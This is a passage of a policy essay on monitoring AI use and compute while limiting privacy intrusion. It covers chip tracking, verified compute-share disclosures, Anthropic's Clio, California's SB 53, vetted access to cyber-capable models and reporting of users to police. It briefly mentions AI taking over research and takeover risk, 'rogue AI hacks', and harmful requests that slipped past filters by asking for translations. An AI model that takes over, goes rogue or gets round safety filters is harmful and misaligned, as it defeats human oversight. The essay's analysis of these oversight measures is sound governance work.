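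Lucid's arrangement addresses the main gap in Kimpson's experiment, the lack of an opponent who could adapt. Independent attackers would give officials a much better idea of how well each method works. They might also find that a method is weaker than its designers thought, which officials should want to know before relying on it.

Amodo wants its tools to confirm narrow claims, such as that certain chips are doing only inference, without requiring the operator to reveal weights, customers' data or unrelated details of the building. Researchers disagree about whether to focus on that claim. Inference-only verification would require a country to stop all training on the monitored chips and prove that they ran only approved models, while training verification would let it continue to train models within agreed limits.

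Inference-only verification is probably easier than training verification, since a verifier does not have to distinguish legal training from illegal training. *AI 2040*, a plan for governing advanced AI, recommends starting with it and moving to verified training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that work on it is useful but warns against devoting most of the field's technical and political effort to it. Lui notes that training verification is arguably harder to build but would allow some training to continue.

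The least restrictive means test gives Lui's position some support. A ban on all training would be easy to monitor without reading anyone's data, but it would also stop a hospital from training a small model on its own scans, so the milder monitoring would require a harsher rule. If the goal is to prevent only very large or dangerous runs, officials should compare each rule together with the monitoring it needs. Inference-only verification may still be the better choice in a short emergency, when a working check on the harsher rule is better than no check on the milder one.

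The feasibility of these checks is also in dispute. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* originally concluded that verifiers would need to meet at least one of several demanding targets, such as accounting for more than 95% of the computation on the monitored chips, and that no prototype had yet met any of them. In a later note, however, the writer judged that engineers could develop the necessary tools at short notice and would probably have prototypes of some within months. A laboratory prototype would still need much more work before it could be used in every large data centre in two rival countries.

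### Telling dangerous computing from ordinary computing

The former government adviser thedavidsj, who compared AI chips with uranium, concluded that there was probably no technical way to pick out only the dangerous uses of chips. If so, governments that wanted to prevent those uses would have to either monitor everything or do nothing.

The claim seems too pessimistic for large training runs. Their danger depends partly on their size, and runs that large leave physical traces because thousands of chips work together for months, exchanging enormous amounts of data and using a great deal of electricity. Kimpson distinguished training from inference almost perfectly on one chip without seeing any of the data. Nobody has shown that a complete system can do the same against a hostile government, but the obstacles are problems of engineering and trust rather than a resemblance between large-scale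 training and other computing.

The claim is much stronger when the danger depends on the content of the work. Running a model to explain to a medical student how a virus spreads takes almost the same calculations as running it to explain this to a terrorist, so a power meter can't be used to distinguish the two. Cankaya considers forbidden uses of permitted models the hardest violations to detect, and doubts that totals, such as how much training a country has done, would reveal hidden violations of detailed rules.

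Even then, a person may not need to read the text. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that the United States and China could use privacy-preserving computation to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. But the objections to automatic scanning would still apply to a program that searched everyone's requests for signs of weapons work, and the results would depend on how accurately the program detected those signs.

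In an intermediate case, a company might train a finished model a little more to remove its safeguards, which takes far fewer chips than building the model. Sensors might detect that training took place, but not whether it made the model more helpful to doctors or to terrorists. To check compliance with a rule against removing safeguards, a verifier would have to test the resulting model, perhaps in a trusted execution environment.

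### Hidden and small groups of chips

None of these methods works on chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Governments could search for secret data centres, for instance with satellites, but Scher and Thiergart think following the chips is more reliable. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and track where they go. New chips might also report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. This might reveal only a chip's general area, and a cheat who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

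Aarne and Petrie would add an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and have intelligence agencies look for anything missing from it. Most of the intrusion would fall on a few manufacturers and large buyers. Aarne and Petrie expect that governments could exempt consumer chips, so an ordinary person with a gaming computer might never notice.

A verifier could check every declared data centre flawlessly and still miss a serious violation, because chip counts will never be perfect. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that it would be hard to know whether a country had diverted 5% of its chips to secret data centres. If the country had 2 million chips, that would be 100,000, far more than the "thousands" that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale.

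Full inspection of declared data centres would not solve this problem either. Officials who read every file in a declared data centre would learn little about an undeclared one, unless the files happened to mention it. Hidden chips are therefore a reason to improve chip tracking and whistleblower protection, but a weak reason to read customers' data.

Small groups of chips are harder to check. Scher and Thiergart warn that companies may learn to spread one large training run across many sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips at each, so inspectors might have to monitor relatively small data centres too. Training methods are also becoming more efficient. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a run that takes 8,000 chips today would take 1,000 in three years and 125 in six. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people could still get small amounts of unregistered compute,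 but they think the system could control the most powerful models, which they consider the greatest risk to international security.

That may be enough for a limit on the largest training runs, but it would not be enough if a few hundred chips could produce something catastrophic. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes severe political obstacles even to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons, and there are far more laptops than weapons. Monitoring every small computer would intrude on almost everyone, and Kimpson's experiment does not show how often this monitoring would find the dangerous ones.

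## Reporting totals instead of records

Officials do not always need to know about particular chips or jobs. Under aggregate reporting, companies disclose totals or patterns and keep the individual records to themselves. Similarly, a health ministry can prepare for a flu epidemic if hospitals report how many patients they have without naming them.

A total is useful only if it measures what officials want to know. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. These totals show how fast the company has grown, but not how much of the money went on building more powerful models and how much on answering customers' requests. That split matters more to a government that wants to slow AI development.

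A total can also reveal more than its publisher intended. Suppose an employer reports that 41 of its staff have asked the company chatbot about depression. One new person joins, and the next report gives the number as 42. Everyone in the office can guess who the extra person is. Adding a little random noise to each figure would make that guess less reliable. A rule against reporting on groups of fewer than 20 people would not help, because both groups are larger than that.

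### A fortnightly account of computing

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed verified compute allocation disclosures. AI companies would regularly publish the share of their computing power they use for each kind of work, and independent auditors would check the figures. The group wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI, and wants competitors and the public to be able to see whether they have.

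*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that limiting large training runs would not be enough for this purpose, because companies also make progress by running experiments to find better algorithms. If a law delayed only the large runs, these improvements would pile up unused. They could cause a sudden jump when the next run went ahead, or a rival country could steal them first. The disclosures therefore cover research as a whole.

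Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure:

1. The company logs every workload, with the chip-hours it used and some details of what it was for.
2. AI systems and human reviewers classify each workload by whether it helps to make AI more capable. Work that improves both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities work.
3. The company adds up the chip-hours. Chips differ in speed, so it converts them all into a common unit, such as hours on an NVIDIA H100. It also estimates how much compute stood idle.
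4. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
5. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Their two examples show a company at full speed and the same company after it has moved compute away from capabilities:

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
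|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

At full speed, capabilities research takes 64% of the company's compute. Another 2% serves customers, but it counts towards capabilities too because the company later trains on the answers it produces. In the version on the project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. (An intelligence explosion is the rapid acceleration they expect once AI takes over AI research.) They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they would use the year to set up a more durable system. They are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

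The shares do not reveal individual jobs. An H100 working at about 40% of its full speed performs roughly 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, so a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. A company with a million such chips has 336 million chip-hours in a fortnight. If 64% of them go to capabilities research, that is about 215 million chip-hours, enough for three runs of that size or for thousands of small experiments, and nobody could tell from the report which it was. The disclosures could therefore support a cap on research, but a government that wanted to limit the size of training runs would still need something like the sensors or repeated jobs described in the last section.

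The shares also depend on what counts as capabilities work. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a narrower definition, so that companies can spend the rest of their compute on safety and on serving the public. In doubtful cases they would count the work as capabilities, because missing research that speeds up AI does more damage than including research that doesn't. They would not worry much about activities that need very little compute.

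That last point is good for privacy. One per cent of a million chips is 10,000 chips running continuously, far more than anyone uses by asking a chatbot for personal advice. An auditor who wants to know how a company divides its compute can therefore ignore almost all of its users.

### When companies want to cheat

A cap on research would give companies a strong reason to misreport. Auditors would have to look for undeclared chips, as in any check on data centres. But even if auditors saw every chip, a company could cheat by labelling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen point out that this need not involve an outright lie, because staff who want more compute may persuade themselves that a doubtful project is safety research.

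The 30 randomly chosen projects should help. The company would pick them with probability proportional to the compute they used. If disguised research took up a tenth of the compute in the supposedly harmless category, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects was disguised research would be about 96%. If it took up a hundredth, the chance would be only 26% in any one report, though it would rise quickly over several months. But the company writes the descriptions, and a misleading one might fool everybody who reads it.

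Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies were under considerable pressure to cheat.

Whether the extra accuracy is worthwhile depends on how the government will use the figures. Suppose the reported share could be off by 6 percentage points. If a company reports using 64% of its compute for capabilities research, the true share is between 58% and 70%, so legislators would know that most of its compute goes to making AI more capable. But under a 15% cap, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, two fifths more than the law allows. The basic version may be accurate enough to inform the public, especially since companies have less reason to cheat when the answer has no consequences for them, but a government would need the stronger version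 to enforce a cap.

The stronger version is likely to bring back some of the intrusion that totals avoid. The public sees only a few percentages, but the log behind them includes the owner, code and data sets for each research job. For each customer, it includes the account, model, time and number of tokens, and usually the transcript of the conversation. An auditor who suspects that a safety project is really capabilities research has to look at the code, which may be one of the company's most valuable secrets.

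Anthropic has already accepted something similar. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and measures how much AI research AI performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk assessment staff. This is much closer to resident inspection than to publishing totals, but as long as the evaluators don't read customers' conversations, most of the intrusion falls on a company that has agreed to it.

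Customers with zero data retention get more protection. Dean and Larsen's log would still show how much these customers used a model and when, but not what they wrote. An AI company could therefore hide research by asking a friendly firm to do it through such an account and pass back the results. An auditor could prevent this by counting all use by these customers as capabilities work. But if a company under a 15% cap used a tenth of its compute to serve them, it would have only 5% left for its own research, and it would soon stop offering zero data retention.

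Asking the few largest customers what they are doing would be a better solution. Other customers' transcripts would add almost nothing to the accuracy of the totals, with or without zero data retention, so a disclosure law could forbid auditors from opening those transcripts.

### Finding patterns in conversations

Compute shares do not show what people use AI for. AI companies could find out by reading conversations, but privacy and the volume of text make that difficult, as *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains. The paper describes a system in which Anthropic's model, Claude, reads the conversations and human analysts see only the general patterns.

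Suppose a tenant asks Claude for help with a letter about damp in her flat. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company's summary of the work, describes how the system would handle her conversation:

1. Claude extracts a few attributes, such as the topic, the language and the number of messages. Its instructions are to leave out private details like her name and address.
2. The system groups the conversation with similar ones, probably from other tenants.
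3. Claude gives the group a title and a short description, perhaps "drafting complaints to landlords".
4. The system places the group inside broader ones, such as "housing" and "legal advice", which analysts can browse.

A group appears only if it contains enough different users or conversations. Otherwise an unusual topic might identify the one person who raised it. Claude also checks each description for identifying details before an analyst sees it.

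Clio sorted a sample of a million conversations by topic without employees having to read them. More than 10% were about developing web and mobile applications, more than 7% about education and nearly 6% about business. Clio also found thousands of smaller groups, including requests for dream interpretations and crossword hints.

Anthropic compared Clio's judgement of which groups were worrying with that of the automatic filters it already used. The correlation was 0.71, which means that the ratings from one system account for about half of the variation in the other's. This doesn't measure accuracy, because both systems could miss the same dangerous conversations. But the disagreements helped reveal errors in the filters. Clio flagged harmful requests that the filters had missed because users had asked for translations. The filters had also sometimes flagged job seekers who wanted advice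 on their own CVs, and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing combat statistics.

Anthropic reports that Clio protected privacy well in its tests but accepts that some private information might still get through, so it audits the protections regularly. The objections to automatic scanning still apply, but Clio's summaries make it harder for an analyst to become curious about a particular person.

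That protection applies fully only when Anthropic uses Clio for research. For safety work, authorised staff can start from a suspicious group and review the individual accounts in it. In September 2024 they found a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Although no single conversation broke the rules, the pattern did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. It did not let Clio punish anyone automatically. But Anthropic could remove the accounts only because it was still able to trace the pattern to them, which a published total would not allow.

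Clio is now part of a broader programme at Anthropic, whose help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes it as one example of how the company studies the use and effects of its products in aggregate. Anthropic has also combined data on Claude's use with a survey of 81,000 users about the economics of AI. Clio did not cover trusted organisations with zero data retention. The automatic alerts Anthropic announced in September 2026 may fill part of that gap, but they flag misuse and do not produce general statistics.

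### One dangerous user

Clio could detect the spammers because many accounts were doing much the same thing. Someone working alone on a biological weapon is much harder to detect. Suppose the minimum group size is 100 users, and three people ask for help with making a toxin. They are too few to form a group, so they either disappear from the results or end up among thousands of chemistry students. If Anthropic lowered the minimum to one, they might appear, but so would everyone with a rare disease. No minimum would reveal a lone poisoner while still hiding a lone patient, because the size of a group doesn't indicate whether its members are dangerous.

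Totals can still guide policy. If a company's filters refuse 200 requests about dangerous pathogens one month and 400 the next, with no change in the filters or the number of users, something has probably changed. The company could test whether its latest model is more helpful to attackers, and a government could require stronger safeguards. Neither would need to know who made the requests. But the rise from 200 to 400 doesn't show whether one of those people has a laboratory. Somebody has to examine individual requests or check who is asking to stop that person.

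A total is also of little use to investigators trying to find out what happened in an attack. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a memorandum that the US Attorney General, Todd Blanche, issued on 3 December. It directs federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records can be used to reliably reconstruct what its staff told an AI system to do and what the system then did. It also asks companies to justify zero data retention. The memorandum creates no new legal duties and does not prescribe how to keep records. A hospital could therefore keep its own log and have its AI provider keep nothing, which would preserve the evidence without giving the provider a copy of every patient's file.

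### Disclosure with powers to verify

California requires some reporting under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI models.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state whether outside evaluators took part, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. If a developer assesses the risks of using a model within the company, it must send a summary to the California Office of Emergency Services. The law also sets rules for reporting serious safety incidents and protects whistleblowers.

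None of this requires officials to read users' conversations. Companies mostly disclose descriptions of their own procedures, which is less intrusive than almost any form of monitoring, but readers will find those descriptions hard to check. Developers may also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These exceptions are reasonable, since publishing a detailed account of how a model could help someone build a weapon would be dangerous, but a company could also use them to hide an embarrassing result. Letting an official see the full text in confidence would prevent most of that abuse without making the secrets public.

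*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as part of an approach that combines disclosure with powers to verify. Companies design their own safeguards, because they have much of the expertise, and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies can then check the claims. The report presents this as a way to act while the evidence is still poor, since strict rules might soon be out of date and waiting might leave people unprotected. It adds that California still needs more capacity to evaluate AI systems, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

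Reporting totals fits the least restrictive means test well, as long as someone has real power to verify them. Even occasional checks can deter false reports. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by putting their compute disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks, then move them as soon as possible to a channel where false figures carry serious penalties, such as financial reports. They think that chief executives who might be liable for a false figure would investigate their own companies more carefully. This added scrutiny would be a considerable benefit and would intrude on nobody outside the company.

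SB 53 has influenced other states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with laws in New York and Illinois, which also concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California now wants to go further, and in November 2026 it announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. Disclosure may have been the right place to start, but officials who want the monitors should be able to name a risk that the reports and occasional checks fail to control.

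Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports one such failure. SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. If a law misses an incident because its threshold is too high, legislators can lower the threshold and leave the reporting duties as they are, so the failure does not show that the state needs to watch more people.

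### Guessing from outside

Governments could avoid imposing even these duties if outsiders could work out the important figures themselves. Compute is a popular basis for regulation partly because it seems measurable from outside. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that laws use compute because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks, and because companies can measure it early.

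On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) reports that most of the models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some of the most capable in the world. An overestimate can be falsely reassuring. If a model took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and outsiders estimated 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the public would think that SB 53 covered a model that was in fact exempt.

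Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Californian one, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The European Union's AI Act already uses that figure to identify models it presumes to be highly capable. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect the company more than most because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, since better algorithms have produced much of the recent progress.

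Other single measures have gaps too. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies set limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the main stage of its training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.

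Even if "most" Claude models took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as Anthropic states, the strongest ones, which matter most, may have taken more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. A regulator could settle this by asking developers only whether each model took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than 10<sup>26</sup>, or something in between, and having an auditor check a few of the answers. Developers would not have to disclose exact figures, which competitors might find useful.

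## Vetting users instead of watching everyone

A company that doesn't read everyone's conversations can still check who is asking before it provides a dangerous capability. Shevlane (2022) named this approach in *Structured Access*. Under structured access, people can use an AI model only on the developer's conditions and never receive a copy. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens some rooms in a building.

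Structured access lies between open release and a ban. Open release means publishing the model's weights, so anyone can use the model for anything and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Under a ban, nobody can use it. Publishing only part of a model is not a sensible compromise. Microsoft researchers, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would make offensive remarks, published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The file was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot.

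A developer that keeps the model on its own computers has more options than one that publishes the weights. It can allow a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions and forbid one that writes spam, choose which users to admit, or limit how many requests each person makes. It can also withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous, whereas nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through the company's website and software, was an early example of this arrangement.

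Structured access restricts people's use of a model less than a ban does, but it intrudes more on their privacy because the developer has to identify users and monitor whether they keep to the conditions. Shevlane noted that developers could do this monitoring in a privacy-preserving way, but treated users' privacy as a question for further work.

### How Mythos became two products

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Automated tests had run a flawed line of code in the video software FFmpeg five million times without detecting the problem. Criminals could have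 used the same skill to break into computers, so Anthropic gave the model only to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

Access has changed repeatedly since then:

- By early June, Anthropic had admitted more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).
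- On 9 June it released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to the selected group. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, but with some safeguards lifted in Mythos.
- On 12 June the White House ordered that no foreign national should use either model, and Anthropic suspended both for all users, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.
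- On 6 October it opened a programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

The release of Fable 5 illustrates the least restrictive means test. In April Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted to block dangerous requests, so it withheld the whole model. Less than three months later it could withhold only the dangerous part, because Fable 5 passed some risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model and answered the rest itself. Somebody who wanted help with a tax return lost nothing. An Anthropic manager admitted to Axios that the filter would also turn away some legitimate security work.

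The order behind the June suspension concerned foreigners, but Americans lost access too. A company that does not know its users' nationality may have to suspend everyone to obey such an order. Identity checks would have made a narrower response possible, but they would also make it easier for governments to exclude people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone is dangerous.

### Who gets in and what they give up

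Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the three levels that the company now offers. OpenAI has two, under the name Daybreak:

| Level | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack tools |
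| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Much the same defensive work as Defense Access |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests and research into flaws |

An individual who applies to Anthropic must show a passport or similar document and describe their security work, and may also have to take a live selfie. The company aims to reply within two days. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also confirm that it runs background checks and give evidence that it does this kind of work professionally. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

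OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid account, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. The key is a sensible condition because without it, anyone who stole a vetted user's password would also get that user's privileges.

Vetted users also give up some confidentiality. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the company's 30-day retention rule still applies by default, and staff may review what automatic systems flag. The records themselves can be dangerous, because if a team uses the model to test a bank's defences, the transcripts may describe vulnerabilities the bank has not yet fixed.

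OpenAI lets some customers who already had zero data retention keep it when they use GPT-6 Cyber, one of its most restricted models, if they set up Private Safety Processing, which hides the text from staff. Vetted access therefore does not always require a company to keep readable records.

OpenAI denies access to anyone under 18 and to people in some regions. Its support staff cannot overrule a failed identity check or explain why it failed. After a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individuals' access, apologised, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of success. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days. It also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police.

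Refusals would be much less arbitrary if applicants had a right to know why they were refused and to appeal to someone independent. Impostors might learn how to pass from full explanations, but a company could at least say whether the problem was the applicant's document, country or proposed work.

### What happens to everyone else

Vetting still requires some monitoring of ordinary users, since a filter has to examine their requests to decide which ones to refuse. But the filter may not need to record those requests or pass them to staff. Imagine a service with 100 million users, of whom 200,000 sometimes need help that looks like hacking and 100 are criminals. Without vetting, the company could refuse all such requests, which would hurt defenders, or have staff read the conversations of 200,000 people to find the 100. With vetting, it can refuse the requests automatically, record nothing,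 and invite people with a good reason to apply, so the other 99.8 million users never have to show a document.

This is much milder than checking every user's identity, but it is less effective than the example implies, because criminals can disguise their requests or pass the identity check under a false pretext. A company may want records of ordinary use to catch them, and Anthropic's 30-day rule covered Fable 5 as well as Mythos 5. So far, then, companies have mostly added vetting to monitoring. A regulator could ask them to show what misuse they have found in unvetted users' records that the filter missed.

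### Does vetting favour large institutions?

The first organisations to get Mythos included some of the world's richest companies. Axios reports that others spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that selective access lets AI companies make money from capabilities they consider too dangerous for the public. AI companies therefore help decide which security firms can compete.

The conditions also suit large organisations better. A small testing firm that lacks a recognised accreditation or similar proof can apply for Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can supply evidence of recent work. The contract for OpenAI's programme removes the usual limits on a customer's liability, a risk that a bank can bear more easily than a two-person consultancy. Independent researchers wait longer for the best tools. They can't apply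 for Daybreak Red, and in Daybreak Blue OpenAI's newest models refuse as much as they do for the public.

One reply is that large companies' work protects everyone. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a dentist with one computer benefits too. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos to the project and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later announced another $35 million in credits for organisations that help volunteers secure widely used software. Willison, an independent developer who had no access, thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

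Shevlane also replies that open release gives everyone the freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it. To share control over how others use it, governments or independent bodies would have to set the rules for access, much as governments decide who may buy alcohol. Shevlane adds that spreading a technology widely does not always help the weak. For example, if everyone could buy modern handcuffs, the police would still be the ones making arrests.

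The comparison with handcuffs is unconvincing for software that finds security flaws, since a small hospital can use it on its own systems without any special authority. The argument about shared benefits is better, but it works best for a head start of a few months. Microsoft won't repair the program that a hospital wrote for its own pharmacy, and attackers will eventually have models as good as Mythos. Shevlane's case for outside rules is the most persuasive of these replies, because such rules would take the decision away from companies that profit from it. The rules could admit applicants according to the risk they pose, and consider their size only if it affected that risk.

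### Reporting suspicious users

If an AI company refuses or bans a dangerous user, that user may just move to another company. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, therefore considers whether AI companies should have to report misuse to a central body. US law offers two models for such a requirement.

The first is the law on child sexual abuse images, which requires online services to report any that they find but does not require them to look. American courts have upheld it for that reason, since the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches restricts the government, not companies that choose to search. De Mello Barreto warns that such a duty can backfire, because a company that doesn't look has nothing to report. OpenAI, at least, has continued to look, and its *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 child-safety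 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Governments asked the company for the content of users' data only 146 times in the same period.

The second model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of customers and their transactions and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974, partly because officials still needed legal process to see the records and because it covered particular kinds of transaction. An equivalent law for AI would prevent companies from avoiding the duty to report misuse by not looking for it, but it would be far more intrusive than the first model. A conversation with a chatbot can reveal much more about someone than a bank transfer, so de Mello Barreto thinks judges might demand stronger safeguards. Programs could search only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts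 to build a biological weapon. The law could forbid companies to hand over other conversations, require them to delete records after a fixed time, and let people sue over improper access.

OpenAI's experience shows how hard it is to decide whom to report. In June 2025 its automatic system flagged a user for possible violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not tell the police because they saw no credible and imminent plan. Eight months later, according to the Canadian police, the user killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told a Canadian minister in a letter that the user also had a second account, which the company discovered only after the user's name became public. O'Leary wrote that under its newer,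 looser criteria OpenAI would have referred the first account to the police.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) notes that US and Canadian law allow a company to disclose a user's data in an emergency but do not require it to. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for failing to warn the police. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, points out that no court has held an AI company to a duty to warn.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Some of its referrals have probably prevented violence. A Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and had noted the places she often visited. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. His lawyer said he had never owned the guns he described.

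Rijo describes a less clear case in Brazil, where police accused a farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Disclosing as little as possible usually protects privacy, but half a conversation could make a suspect look more or less dangerous than the full conversation would.

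Looser criteria catch more would-be killers but also more innocent people. If 500 million people used a chatbot and the company wrongly reported one innocent user in a million, the police would receive 500 false reports. If 50 users were planning a murder and the company caught 90% of them, the police would also receive 45 correct reports. The reporting might still be worthwhile, since the police can investigate before they arrest anyone, but the burden on the 500 could be severe. OpenAI has not published what proportion of its referrals were justified. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI's first Community Safety Report will appear in early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not promised to include referral counts by country.

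Reporting comes on top of monitoring, because a company can report only what it has seen. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems analyse users' content and behaviour, and trained staff then read the flagged conversations in context. Every user is therefore monitored, although the police learn about very few of them.

OpenAI's referrals also go well beyond catastrophic risk, as does a report to police by its competitor Anthropic. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) says a Florida woman faces a serious criminal charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. A law limited to biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure would not have covered the murder threats in Florida, and probably would not have covered Tumbler Ridge. Legislators who passed such a law should expect pressure to widen it after the next shooting.

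### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also try to make a model without the dangerous ability, so that nobody needs to check who is using it. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

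Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model and kept the rest. This is likely partly because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can understand a large program and find its mistakes can probably find the ones an attacker would exploit, even if it has read little about attacks. Removal might work better for more specialised knowledge, such as a laboratory method for making a virus more infectious.

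If a developer removes a capability from a model, nobody has to identify themselves or let anyone read their conversations, but every user loses that capability, including defenders. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who does not want people to use a model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical texts from the training data, or keep them and refuse users who want diagnoses. The second option keeps the knowledge available to a novelist or a medical historian, but it requires vetting users.

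Moonshot could not really choose to vet users instead of monitoring everyone, because it published the model's weights on 4 November. Once people can run a model on their own computers, the developer cannot vet or monitor them. Removing material from the training data is one of the few measures that still have some effect, at least until someone trains the model on what was removed. It replaces monitoring for open models, but judging by Moonshot's figures, it is a weak replacement where hacking is concerned.

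### Screening orders for DNA

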